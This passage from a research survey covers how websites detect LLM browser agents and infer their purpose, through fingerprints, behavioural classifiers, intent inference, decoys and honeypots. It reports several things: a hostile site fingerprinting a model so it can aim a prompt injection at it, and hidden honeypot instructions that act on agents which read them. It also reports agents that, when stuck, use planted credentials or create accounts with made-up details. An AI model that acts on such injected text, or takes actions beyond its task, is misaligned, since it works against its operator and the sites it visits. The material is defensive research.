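Much of this comes from the harness. Skyvern's published code, for example, inserts most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters, at fixed 10-millisecond intervals. The interval is the same whether the operator wants to buy shoes or try stolen passwords. Instructions can also matter, though less often. When the instructions for the forum task were to type the reply and not paste it, only Claude for Chrome changed its method.

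A second team's study, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), used seven pages designed to bring out differences in how agents read a website. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel, and a quiz had answer buttons whose hidden labels didn't match the visible text. The team ran six agents (AutoGen, BrowserUse, Skyvern, and agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) 30 times each, and recorded 30 people and three conventional crawlers for comparison. Only AutoGen and BrowserUse clicked the button that appeared under the pointer. The other four agents skipped the last page in every run, which the researchers attribute to those agents planning the whole route before starting. The classifier identified every agent and every person correctly from behaviour alone.

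The two studies report different behaviour for some agents. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents moved the pointer from one click to the next and entered text one character at a time. Wang and colleagues saw no pointer movement from any agent and found that ChatGPT Agent pasted its text. The teams used different models and ran them differently, so a rule based on one study's data could have missed a similarly named agent in the other.

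Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the behaviour-only score levelled off after about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task. Adding browser traits shortened this to about one minute. Kang and colleagues found that their combined classifier exceeded an F1 score of 0.60 after three requests, mainly because of network and header data, and improved as more behavioural data came in.

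Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with a defence that many websites already use, the two AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan. They switched these on and sent all seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare stopped only Manus. It lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised the agent because Manus identifies itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, but those companies' agents still completed their tasks. The comparison doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products or the session-long detection it introduced later in the year.

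### Signals that arrive before any behaviour

A site that wants to decide whether a visitor is an AI agent before it clicks on anything has to use the address, the handshake, the headers and the browser traits. Fayolle and colleagues studied these on ten copies of a small website, nine of them with different defences or combinations of defences. To succeed, a visitor had to get past any defence and submit a form containing a code that changed on every visit. The researchers collected 1,383 usable visits from six LLM agents, three browser automation tools, three simple scrapers and themselves.

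The file robots.txt and a filter on declared browser names each stopped only one tool, the scraper Scrapy, which obeys robots.txt by default. Proof of work stopped none of the agents, but it stopped all three scrapers because they can't run the necessary script. The most effective single defence was a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo, which only OpenClaw, ChatGPT Agent and one of the two tested versions of Claude for Chrome got through. ChatGPT Agent then failed Cloudflare's Turnstile check because the page never finished verifying it. Only OpenClaw and that one version of Claude for Chrome passed everything.

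Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, and the researchers recorded these visits as blocked even though the failures had nothing to do with detection. Agents that refused typically cited safety rules against getting around such checks. A determined operator could have used a model that would comply. By contrast, Cloudflare's free bot protection let through simple scrapers that openly identified themselves, probably because their requests came from a university's reputable addresses.

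When Fayolle and colleagues combined all their data, the classifier identified agents with an F1 of 0.99, including for the agents that no defence had stopped. The table compares their results with those of the other two teams. The teams tested different clients and grouped their signals differently, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Signal | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
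|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 0.54 | not scored | not scored |
| Handshake | 0.42 | 0.74 | not scored |
| HTTP headers | included in browser traits | 0.79 | not scored |
| Browser traits | 0.93 | not scored | 0.82 |
| Timing of requests | not scored | 0.85 | not scored |
| Behaviour on the page | not scored | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| All signals together | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Addresses and handshakes did a poor job of distinguishing agents from people because several agents ran on the researchers' own computers, where they shared a connection and often a browser with the people they were compared with. Agents in the cloud were easier to identify, and the handshake alone identified ChatGPT Agent every time.

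Kang and colleagues found a similar split. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents had almost identical handshakes and headers, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from either. BrowserUse was easy to identify from its headers. A browser labels each request with its context, such as opening a page or loading an image within one. In 89% of BrowserUse's requests, these labels contradicted one another in ways that a real browser's would not.

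Some of these differences may reflect the computer rather than the agent. Kang and colleagues suspect that the order in which an agent offers encryption methods depends on whether its host machine has hardware for one of them. If so, moving the agent to a different server could change its handshake. When they repeated the test without the features most likely to reveal the machine or network, the scores for handshakes and headers fell only slightly, to 0.71 and 0.74.

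### The model inside the agent

An agent's product name doesn't always reveal its model, since many harnesses can run several. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could identify the model from actions and timing alone. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, and gave each one 1,050 tasks that involved answering questions using Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and movement between pages.

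The study's headline F1 score of 96% is for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of four sets of tasks. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set. The lowest score for any model was 45%, still well above the roughly 7% expected from guessing.

Most of the information that identified a model came from the timing of its actions. Models differed in how long they paused before acting and in how much those pauses varied. The classifier needed a long visit to measure these differences well. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Models that answered more questions correctly were not clearly easier or harder to recognise.

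The fingerprint did not carry over from one harness to another. Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of the models in BrowserUse. A classifier scored about 0.80 to 0.83 when trained and tested on the same harness, but only 0.10 to 0.21 when trained on one and tested on the other. Guessing among six models would score 0.17. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site can therefore learn to recognise a model in more than one harness, but it needs examples from each.

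Changing the website lowered scores nearly as much. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia visits and tested on Amazon visits, or the reverse, scored between 26% and 30%.

The researchers also tested how well the classifier could recognise unfamiliar models. They left each model out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its visits from those of the known models. A score of 0.5 again means guessing. Most models scored above 0.6, which is weak, and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest to identify when it was in the training data, scored as low as 0.38 when it was not, which means the classifier tended to rate its visits as more familiar than those of models it had trained on.

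### Agents and ordinary scripts

Some website owners now want visits from LLM agents but not from simple scripts, which can submit junk in bulk without the cost of running a model. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, studied how a site could tell the two apart. Twelve people, six kinds of scripted bot and three LLM agents made 720 visits to a test shop, where they had to put Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive or wireless mice in the cart. Three of the bots were disguised. One used real mouse and keyboard events to look like a person, and two ran fixed scripts through tools that LLM agents normally use.

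Handshakes did not separate the bots from the agents, because clients that used the same tools had the same fingerprints. Timing looked more promising, with a median gap between requests of 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for bots. But the researchers consider timing unreliable on its own, since a script can easily add pauses.

They therefore combined 40 features of the browser and of the visitor's behaviour. They trained four kinds of classifier on two of the three tasks at a time and tested them on the third. On average, the classifiers labelled 95.8% of visits correctly, and none mistook a person for a program or a program for a person. The best made no mistakes, while the two weakest each labelled 46 or 47 of 360 bot visits as agents. This test was harder than one on a random split of similar visits, because both the task and the human participants were new to the classifiers.

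Xu and Li also tried questioning the client directly. Their challenge is a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, full of distracting figures, followed by a question such as which of two receptors had the higher value in a drug test. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with median times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Two simple text-matching scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

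A correct answer is evidence that a language model took part. As Xu and Li acknowledge, a malicious agent can pass as easily as any other, much as a malicious person can pass a CAPTCHA. An operator can also have a model answer the challenge once and then use a simple script to handle everything after that.

### How far the results carry over to a real website

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which every visit was from a client that the classifier had trained on, so it only had to choose from a list. A real site also receives visits from uncatalogued agents and new versions of familiar ones. Wang and colleagues point out that their classifier isn't designed to identify agents it hasn't seen, and Kang and colleagues did not test theirs on later versions. Fayolle and colleagues ran their classifier on about four months of uninvited traffic to their sites and found no clear match with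 any of the agents they had studied. They consider this unsurprising because most of the visitors were indexing and scanning bots. The result doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise agents launched by anyone else.

A familiar agent can be harder to recognise when it performs a new task. When Wang and colleagues trained on two of their tasks and tested on the third, the F1 score based on behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it to at least 0.93. However, the agents that ran locally shared three computers, and the researchers note that the traits largely reflect the machines, so the improvement may partly come from recognising the same computers.

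The human samples are small and narrow. Wang and colleagues recruited undergraduates. Everyone in the study by Kang and colleagues used the same laptop, so the classifier may have learned some features of that laptop rather than of people. Xu and Li tested on 24 visits from four people, and Fayolle and colleagues used 40 visits from two of their own machines. A person who navigates by keyboard, or whose password manager fills in the login form, produces little mouse movement or typing and could resemble an agent. Samples this small are unlikely to include many such people.

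Kang and colleagues' perfect score on 30 human visits also can't rule out an error rate close to 10%. A classifier that mistakes one person in ten for an agent would still get through 30 visits without a mistake about 4% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 visits from different people without a mistake. A site with millions of human visitors needs that kind of evidence before it blocks anyone automatically.

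The mix of visitors in Wang and colleagues' data was also artificial, with agents making 93% of the visits. Where agents are rarer, the same error rates produce lower precision, as they do when abuse is rare.

The agents mostly ran with their normal settings, and few tried to avoid detection. Fayolle and colleagues tested the stealth modes that some agents offer and found that these often made the agents easier to detect. No team tested an operator who had studied the classifier and was trying to defeat it, though Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays and standardised instructions made a classifier less accurate until they retrained it.

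The strongest signals require the visitor's browser to run the site's script, so a service doesn't get them when an agent calls an API directly. Of the remaining signals, timing scored 0.85 in Kang and colleagues' study when the classifier could use a whole visit, but only about 0.3 after the first few requests. None of the five studies shows that a service could identify agents this accurately from API calls alone.

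### What identification adds to a judgement of purpose

All five teams labelled visits by who or what made them. They didn't compare harmful visits with harmless ones, so their classifiers couldn't learn the difference. The agents booked flights, filled carts, looked up facts and posted comments on test pages, all at the researchers' request. Wang and colleagues write that they detect agents "regardless of intent", which their data can support.

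Fayolle and colleagues came closest to varying the purpose. In some visits, their prompts allowed the agents to use exploits, outside CAPTCHA solvers and other ways around a defence. These prompts did not raise the agents' overall success rate, and the researchers report no significant effect on the handshake. A site that looked only at the handshake would have had no sign that the instructions had changed.

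Identification can still help indirectly, for example by letting a site check a client's stated identity. If a visitor identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser but sends the contradictory headers of BrowserUse, the site knows the stated identity is false. Like any forged header, though, a false identity is only a weak sign of intent.

Knowing the agent also helps a site interpret odd behaviour, because it gives the site some idea of how competent the client is. Fayolle and colleagues found that when the Prosopo CAPTCHA stopped Skyvern, the agent sometimes reloaded the page endlessly, or went to Prosopo's own website and tried to open an account with made-up details. In the same tests, ChatGPT Agent sometimes got stuck at Turnstile, went to neighbouring test sites and clicked buttons there. Either behaviour could look like an attack in a server log. A site that recognises the agent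 and knows its usual failures has a plausible innocent explanation, though an attacker could use the same agent and have their requests explained away too.

A site that has kept records of past abuse can also use the agent's identity as evidence. Suppose half of all abusive sessions at a shop come from one open-source agent, but only 5% of benign sessions do. Seeing that agent then multiplies the odds of abuse by ten. If one session in a thousand is abusive, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 1%. That could justify closer scrutiny of that agent's sessions at login, but about 99 of every 100 would still be benign. The figure would also go out of date as soon as abusers switched to another agent.

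Fingerprints are much less useful for linking requests to a particular operator. Two customers of the same cloud agent may have nearly the same fingerprint because they use the same company's machines and software. If a site counts their requests together, one customer's abuse makes the other look guilty. The agent's provider can often use its account records to tell the two apart, so a site that has identified the agent at least knows whom to ask. Open-source agents that anyone can run may have no such provider.

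Lugoloobi and colleagues present their results mainly as a security risk. A hostile website that recognises the model behind a visiting agent could choose a prompt injection known to work on that model and hide it from every other visitor. If the attack succeeded, the agent might then act against its operator's wishes on other websites, where its fingerprint would probably be unchanged.

When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested it on another, its F1 fell from 75–79% to 41–50%. The models, harness and website were the same, but the models behaved differently because the questions called for different searches. An agent's trace therefore depends on its task as well as its software. This makes agents harder to identify, but some information about the task may be recoverable from the trace, which would help in inferring an agent's purpose.

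## Experiments on recovering an agent's purpose

A few experiments try to recover the agent's task, which none of the identification studies attempted. Some infer the task from the requests, others compare the requests with the service's intended purpose, and others place bait on the service and observe which agents take it.

### Reading the task from tool calls

Many agents use outside tools, such as maps or booking systems, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how much the company running a tool server could learn about the person behind the agent. Their setting resembles an ordinary API, and the server never receives what the user typed. For each call, it has the tool's documentation, the arguments the agent supplied and the result the tool returned.

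IntentMiner gives this material to a language model one call at a time, in three steps:

1. From the tool's name and description, the model infers what someone would generally use the tool for.
2. It compares the arguments with the inputs listed in the documentation and adds details such as names and places.
3. It checks the result against the inferred purpose and corrects the purpose if they don't fit.

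The model then combines the purposes of all the calls into one statement. Suppose a user asks which languages people speak in Brazil. The tool's name shows only that someone wants to know a country's languages. The argument, "BR", gives the country's code, and the result, Portuguese, confirms that the code means Brazil.

Yao and colleagues tested IntentMiner on 1,043 dialogues with tool calls from ToolACE, a collection in which language models play the user, the agent and the tools. Three other language models judged whether each inferred purpose matched the user's original request. On average, they accepted 73% to 86% of the answers, depending on which of six models inferred the purpose. IntentMiner scored about 17% better on average than baselines in which two of the six models were given a general instruction to infer the purpose, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Leaving out any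 one of its three steps lowered its score by 14% to 22%, and without the arguments it also missed many of the names and places.

API calls alone can therefore reveal quite precisely what an ordinary user asked for. But this works largely because an honest agent copies the arguments of its calls from the user's request. In one example, a call to a food recommender listed high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes, which left the server little to infer.

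Detecting a hidden bad purpose is a different problem. The simulated users in ToolACE say what they want, and Yao and colleagues did not test IntentMiner on users who conceal something, so they report no false alarm rate for abuse. On the ticket site, even a perfect version of IntentMiner would show only that each of the reseller's ten accounts was being used to buy two seats.

Even with honest users, IntentMiner recovers the task better than the reason for it. One user planned to invest in a bank and asked for its quarterly report, some financial ratios and a credit check. IntentMiner inferred that the user was considering an investment or a loan, because the calls fit both.

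### Inferring tasks from network traffic

An observer on the network, such as an internet provider, sees less of each request than the server does, but can follow an agent from site to site. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested what such an observer could learn about agents that research a question by visiting dozens of websites. They showed a language model five lists of visited sites with the prompts that produced them, then gave it a new list and asked for the prompt.

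Another model scored the guesses from 0 to 1. Guesses about the agent GPT Researcher scored 0.77 on the kind of task, such as comparing or planning, but only 0.52 on the task's exact subject. Guesses about BrowserUse and AutoGen, whose trails revealed less, scored 0.54 and 0.57 on the kind of task. Each figure comes from 20 test prompts.

A single website is in a much worse position than an internet provider to infer an agent's task, because it sees only the agent's visits to its own pages. When Jeong and colleagues cut the lists of visited sites to 2%, which leaves one or two sites, the score for identifying the kind of task fell from 0.77 to 0.35. But a website does see the full address of every page the agent requests from it, and giving the observer full addresses instead of site names raised the overall rating a model gave the guesses from 0.42 to 0.60. Adding the timing of the visits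 did not consistently improve the guesses, although timing was the best clue to which model was running an agent.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied an observer on the connection between agents and their language model who could see only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including coding, bargaining and contract analysis. A classifier identified the kind of task correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, it was correct 67% to 78% of the time. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams led by a central planner and tested on teams whose members talked directly to one another, or the reverse.

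A website can't use this method, because an agent's traffic to its model doesn't pass through the sites it visits. The ten categories also describe kinds of work, any of which could be done for a good or bad purpose.

The same researchers did include one suspicious category, "adversarial request", in a separate test in which people's prompts went straight to a model. One prompt in six belonged to this category, and the classifier recognised 71% of these from the encrypted responses with a precision of 66%, which implies a false positive rate of about 7%. At that rate, if only one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, precision would fall to about 1%.

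Traffic can also reveal something about the user. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes inferring a person's broad occupation from the specialised agents they use. For example, using a diagnosis agent suggests that the person is a doctor. The inference depends on first identifying the agent, a step for which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an F1 of 0.866.

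### Judging requests by what the service is for

A service can avoid guessing at the sender's whole plan by asking whether a request fits the service's own purpose. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, developed this idea at Microsoft for companies whose own AI agents receive requests from outside. They first have a language model write a profile of the receiving agent from the company's policies, the agent's role and its technical configuration. The profile lists what the agent is for, which tools and data it may use, and what it must refuse. A second model then reads each incoming request and puts it in one of four classes, shown here with examples from a shoe shop's assistant:

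- **Benign** requests fit the profile, such as a question about sizes.
- **Out-of-scope** requests don't fit it but are not attempts at misuse, such as a customer asking for a cake recipe.
- **Abusive** requests deliberately turn the agent to another use without attacking its security, such as getting the shop's assistant to write software for free.
- **Malicious** requests have an explicit attack as their goal, such as extracting other customers' addresses.

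The same text can belong to different classes at different services. For example, a request to analyse a prompt injection is ordinary work for a security company's agent but out of scope for a travel agency's.

Copty and colleagues tested the classifier on 887 generated requests to 35 invented agents. They compared it with the same model given the request alone, and given the request plus the original policies and configuration. The table gives F1 scores.

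| What the classifier read | Benign | Out-of-scope | Abusive | Malicious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% | 43% |
| Request and original documents | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| Request and profile | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% | 79% |

The profile helped most with out-of-scope requests, which the classifier had mostly mislabeled as benign when given the original documents. For example, a request for a cake recipe looks benign unless the classifier has a clear statement that the assistant sells shoes.

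The generated data make the task easier than it would be on real traffic. The researchers fixed each label first, and a language model then wrote a request to match it. A second model removed requests that showed too little evidence of their class, so the test contains few of the ambiguous cases that a real service would find hardest. A manual check of 100 of the remaining requests found 98 correctly labelled. This confirms that the labels fit the text, but the check could not compare them with a real sender's purpose because a model wrote every request.

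The distinction between out-of-scope and abusive requests is especially hard to apply to a real service, because it depends on whether the sender is misusing the service deliberately. In the test, the generating procedure determined this. A real service can compare a request with its own profile, but it would have to infer whether any misuse is deliberate from the same words a confused customer might use. A request can also fit a shop's profile perfectly even though the sender is a thief ordering shoes with a stolen card.

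Copty and colleagues also used AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated tasks containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. A monitor read the full record of each of about 10,500 runs and judged whether the hijacking had succeeded, which could be checked against the simulation. The monitor with a profile scored 0.949, while AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with its user's request, scored 0.909. A score of 0.5 again means guessing.

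At the reported fixed threshold, however, the profile monitor raised more false alarms. Its precision of 76% implies false alarms in about 9% of the runs where no hijacking succeeded, compared with about 1% for AlignmentCheck. Neither figure measures how often the monitors would flag normal use, since only 97 of the runs contained no attack. An outside website could not run this kind of monitor because it has no access to the agent's instructions or its activity elsewhere.

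### Why touching a decoy is strong evidence

A service can also set up situations where benign and abusive clients are likely to behave differently. One way is to plant a decoy, which is a page, link or credential that no legitimate visitor has reason to use. For example, a shop might leave a fake administrator password in an old backup file and wait for someone to try it at the login page.

Using the fake password is strong evidence of abuse if benign clients almost never do it. Suppose that one client in a thousand is abusive and that 30% of abusive clients try the password. How much an attempt then tells the shop depends almost entirely on how many benign clients make the same attempt:

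| Benign clients that try the password | Probability that a client trying it is abusive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% |

However, a client that doesn't try the password is almost as likely to be abusive as before, because 70% of abusive clients in this example never try it.

The type of decoy also affects what an interaction with it reveals. A link hidden on the screen but present in the page's code catches any program that follows every link, including a harmless indexing bot, so it mainly shows that the visitor is automated. Use of a planted password reveals more about intent, because the client has to find a credential nobody gave it and then try to log in with it.

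The assumption behind the table may not hold for LLM agents. Some read a page's code, which can contain links that a person would never see. When they get stuck, they may try things their operators never asked for, as ChatGPT Agent did at Turnstile. An operator may also ask for something thorough, such as a list of every page on a site. If even one benign agent in a thousand tries the password, most of the clients that the decoy catches are benign.

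### Tests of decoys against LLM agents

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured how often attacking agents took a decoy and what the decoy added to ordinary security. The target was a mock API holding protected records, with a debugging page that leaked the real access key. A small language model, told where to look, found the key and exported the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the page, the model never succeeded. When the page offered a fake key instead, the model again exported nothing, but it used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. The decoy therefore protected the records no better than removing the page did, but it helped identify which client was attacking.

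Decoy placement matters a great deal. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys elsewhere, in a backup file and an outdated part of the API. In both sessions with decoys, the attacking agent had no need to explore, so it went straight to the real key, exported the records within six requests and never touched a decoy.

Ghifiardi's main study had no benign clients, so it gives no false alarm rate. A further set of trials included one legitimate agent alongside several attackers. In three of these trials, a language model ran the legitimate agent. One of the three had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. Another saw the fake key and didn't use it, and the third ran out of time. Three trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a benign agent can use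 a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block used in the study.

A larger experiment used much more capable attackers. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read the source code of web applications with known vulnerabilities, predict where an attacker would attack, and design decoy pages, fake entry points and fake credentials based on those predictions. If a client interacted with a decoy or sent an attack to one of the predicted weak spots, a router classed it as an attacker and sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

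An attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, broke into 20 of 40 without the defence and none with it, though only 31 of its defended runs were valid. On 20 applications not used to design the defence, the number ARTEX broke into fell from 15 to none. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute.

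In the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the deciding signal for identification was a decoy or fake entry point 23 times and an attack on a predicted weak spot 28 times. The decoys were most useful where the prediction had failed. Claude's plans named the vulnerable code for only 22 of 39 applications, and in several of the other cases a decoy exposed ARTEX before it reached the vulnerable code.

This test also comes closest to measuring false alarms. After each defended run, Roh and colleagues sent a harmless crawler through the application. In 117 runs, the router never classed the crawler as an attacker. It marked it as suspect twice, both times on an application whose broken links produced a burst of errors. If the runs were independent, a router with a false alarm rate of 2.5% would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing no false alarms in 117 runs.

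The crawler was also an easy case. It only followed links, and the researchers note that it didn't log in, search, upload files or call an API. The benign client most likely to try a password it has found is an LLM agent with a task to finish, and the crawler was not one. A mistake would also be serious, because the router never moves a client back, so a wrongly classified customer would keep using a fake copy of the shop.

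Other decoys are meant mainly to occupy attackers. *AgentSnare* (2026) advertised a fake maintenance login in page headers, code comments and robots.txt, and tested it on 15 applications against attackers built on four models. Roh and colleagues report that none of these attackers broke into a real application within three attempts. This kind of test measures how well decoys divert attackers, but it doesn't measure how often they catch innocent visitors. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes.

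### Honeypots on the open internet

A honeypot is a server placed on the open internet with no real users, so every visitor is at least a little suspicious. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran one for Palisade Research to find out whether AI agents were already breaking into computers. It imitated a badly secured server that accepts remote logins, and they placed it at ten addresses in several countries.

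To identify LLM agents, the researchers hid instructions in the text the server displayed, for example telling any language model reading it to run a meaningless command called "cat8193". An ordinary attack script ignores such text, but a person might follow it out of curiosity, so they also measured response times. Their own test agents answered in about 1.7 seconds, which is faster than a person can read and type.

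In the roughly three months up to January 2025, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight came from what the researchers call potential AI agents, meaning only that they followed the hidden instructions. The researchers suspect that one of the eight was a person, because it paused for more than ten seconds between commands. They give no false alarm rate and don't estimate how many agents ignored the instructions, so the true number could be lower or higher than eight. The figure is also old for a field that has changed so quickly.

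The hidden instructions reveal what kind of client is connecting, but the evidence of its purpose comes from the setting. There are few innocent explanations for a stranger logging in to someone else's server and running commands. On a shop's website, however, an agent that ran "cat8193" might be a customer's shopping assistant.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates AI services, including model servers, commercial AI interfaces and MCP tools. It answers every request with a prepared response, without running a model or carrying out any commands, and records what the client was trying to make it do. It also contains planted credentials, and some of its responses include unique markers. If a marker came back, it would show that a client had passed the text through a language model.

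Over eight weeks from May to July 2026, a honeypot server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of these addresses, 71% sent only one request, and almost two thirds of all requests were for the home page or the list of available models. Many of the addresses belonged to known services that scan the whole internet, some of them for research. Contact with a honeypot is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, even though the server has no legitimate users.

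Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a hidden program that would have searched the server for passwords and access keys to dozens of services and returned them to the sender. The content of a single request was enough to show what the sender was trying to do, without any history or fingerprint. Hammouchi and Lenzini found two versions of the program, the second more capable and sent three days later, but they could not determine who had sent it or whether one operator was behind all three addresses.

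Nobody used a planted credential, none of the markers came back, and no agent carried out a series of tool calls. Hammouchi and Lenzini had not leaked the credentials anywhere that thieves would find them, so the first result is weak evidence about how well such credentials work. The absence of agents is also hard to interpret, because the honeypot ran in only one place for a short time, and a capable agent could have asked it a question that needed reasoning, received a canned answer and left. A false alarm rate can't be calculated from such a deployment, because nobody knows which of the 2,342 addresses belonged to harmless visitors.

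## Measurements of agents and bots on live websites

Honeysites are whole websites that researchers set up as honeypots. They avoid a circular problem that Li, Amin Azad and colleagues describe in *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021). Training a bot detector requires traffic already sorted into people and programs, but sorting that traffic requires a good bot detector. Li and colleagues registered domain names that nobody had ever used and told no one about them, so any visitor was almost certainly a program.

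Researchers ran 100 honeysites, which are websites set up to attract and record bots, from January to August 2020. Each site had a working copy of a common web application such as WordPress. The sites received 26.4 million requests from 287,017 IP addresses, or about 37,750 requests per site per month.

### How a visit gets the label "malicious"

Li and colleagues labelled visits by what the client asked for. They counted a client as malicious if it submitted data to a login page, which strangers had no reason to use, or if it requested a file that did not exist. The domains had no history, so no old link could have led to a missing file, and a client that asked for one was probably checking for vulnerable software. They counted search-engine crawlers and known survey scanners as benign, and checked their names against address records. They put everything else in a gray category.

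| Label | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 15,064,878 | 57% |
| Benign | 347,386 | 1.3% |
| Gray | 11,015,403 | 41.7% |

Nearly nine in ten of the requests labeled malicious were login attempts, usually as "admin" with a common password or the site's own name. There is hardly any innocent reason to guess a stranger's administrator password, so the label is sound for these requests.

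The rule about missing files is weaker. Bots requested files ending in .env, which often contain passwords, 29,713 times, and most of these bots were probably malicious. But a researcher surveying how many sites expose such files would send the same request. An LLM agent might also guess that a site has a "/pricing" page, because most shops do, and the rule would count a wrong guess as an attack.

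Clients mostly ended up in the gray category because they did so little. Half of all addresses sent a single request with nothing obviously malicious in it and never came back. Li and colleagues suspect that these clients were building lists of sites for other bots to visit later, or looking for something the honeysites didn't have. If an attacker later used such a list, the harmless-looking visit was the first step of an attack, but no one could tell that from the site's log.

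Some kinds of abuse can't occur on a honeysite because it has no customers to defraud, no scarce stock to buy up and no advertisements to click.

The malicious share also depends on whether requests or addresses are counted. Malicious traffic made up 57% of requests but came from only 27% of addresses, because some attackers sent a very large number of requests. Two surges in traffic produced 40% of all requests in the study. But 99.6% of the password-guessing addresses made fewer than ten attempts on a site before moving on, so a limit of ten failed logins per address would have missed almost all of them.

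Li and colleagues also linked requests from different addresses by writing each visitor's IP address, in coded form, into the links that the honeysites served. If one address collected a link and another followed it, the two were probably working together. This happened in 43% of the requests that carried a valid code. Those requests came from large crawlers, such as Google's, that divide their work among many machines, so a site can't treat coordination between addresses as a sign of abuse. Malicious bots never followed a link that another address had collected. They may still have cooperated, because this method can't detect cooperation between addresses that each start afresh at the home page.

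### Bots that only need to read the page

Some abuse requires only loading a page. In impression fraud, a program opens pages so that advertisers pay for ads that no person saw, and its requests can be the same as a human reader's. Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues point out in *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) that an obscure honeysite is a poor place to study such bots because it mostly attracts crawlers that have no reason to hide.

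The researchers bought traffic from several commercial bot services and gave each service a web address ending in its own random string, so any request for that address had to come from that service. They could therefore label the traffic without relying on the bots' behavior. They found that the bots' disguises were often inconsistent, with browser traits that don't belong together or that change implausibly between visits. These inconsistencies reveal a disguise, but the researchers knew the visits were fake because they had bought them, and an ordinary website doesn't have that knowledge.

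Fayolle and colleagues also left their honeysites open to uninvited visitors from January 8 to May 8, 2026, except during the weeks when they ran their own tests. The visitors included simple scrapers, security scanners, search engines, and the AI crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, OpenAI and Perplexity. Most ran no scripts, and none clearly matched the interactive agents from the laboratory tests.

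Honeysites don't attract shopping agents, because a shopping agent goes where its customer sends it, and no customer sends one to a site that nobody has heard of. The companies that filter traffic for real shops can best observe the agents that visit them, and nearly all the figures on these agents come from those companies.

### False names

The simplest evidence about a client is the name in its User-Agent line. Li and colleagues checked requests bearing the names of four search engines against the engines' own address records:

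| Name given | Requests | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingbot | 77,618 | 77,574 | 99.9% |
| Yandexbot | 4,894 | 4,785 | 97.8% |
| Googlebot | 233,024 | 210,917 | 90.5% |
| Baidubot | 2,284 | 61 | 2.7% |

A name was therefore nearly conclusive for one search engine and nearly worthless for another. Browser names were worse. Of 30,233 clients that presented themselves as Chrome or Firefox, the handshakes showed 27,860 to be something else, mostly simple programming tools. (The paper gives the share as at least 86.2%, although these counts come to 92%.)

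Impostors have since started using AI companies' names. HUMAN Security's *CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic* reports that a significant share of requests sent under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. HUMAN, which sells bot detection, attributes this to the exemptions from blocking and rate limits that many sites grant to well-known AI crawlers. *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years* (Manic, 2026) includes a site owner's report that the largest "AI crawler" on the site was really a scanner that used a nonprofit's name while looking for credentials.

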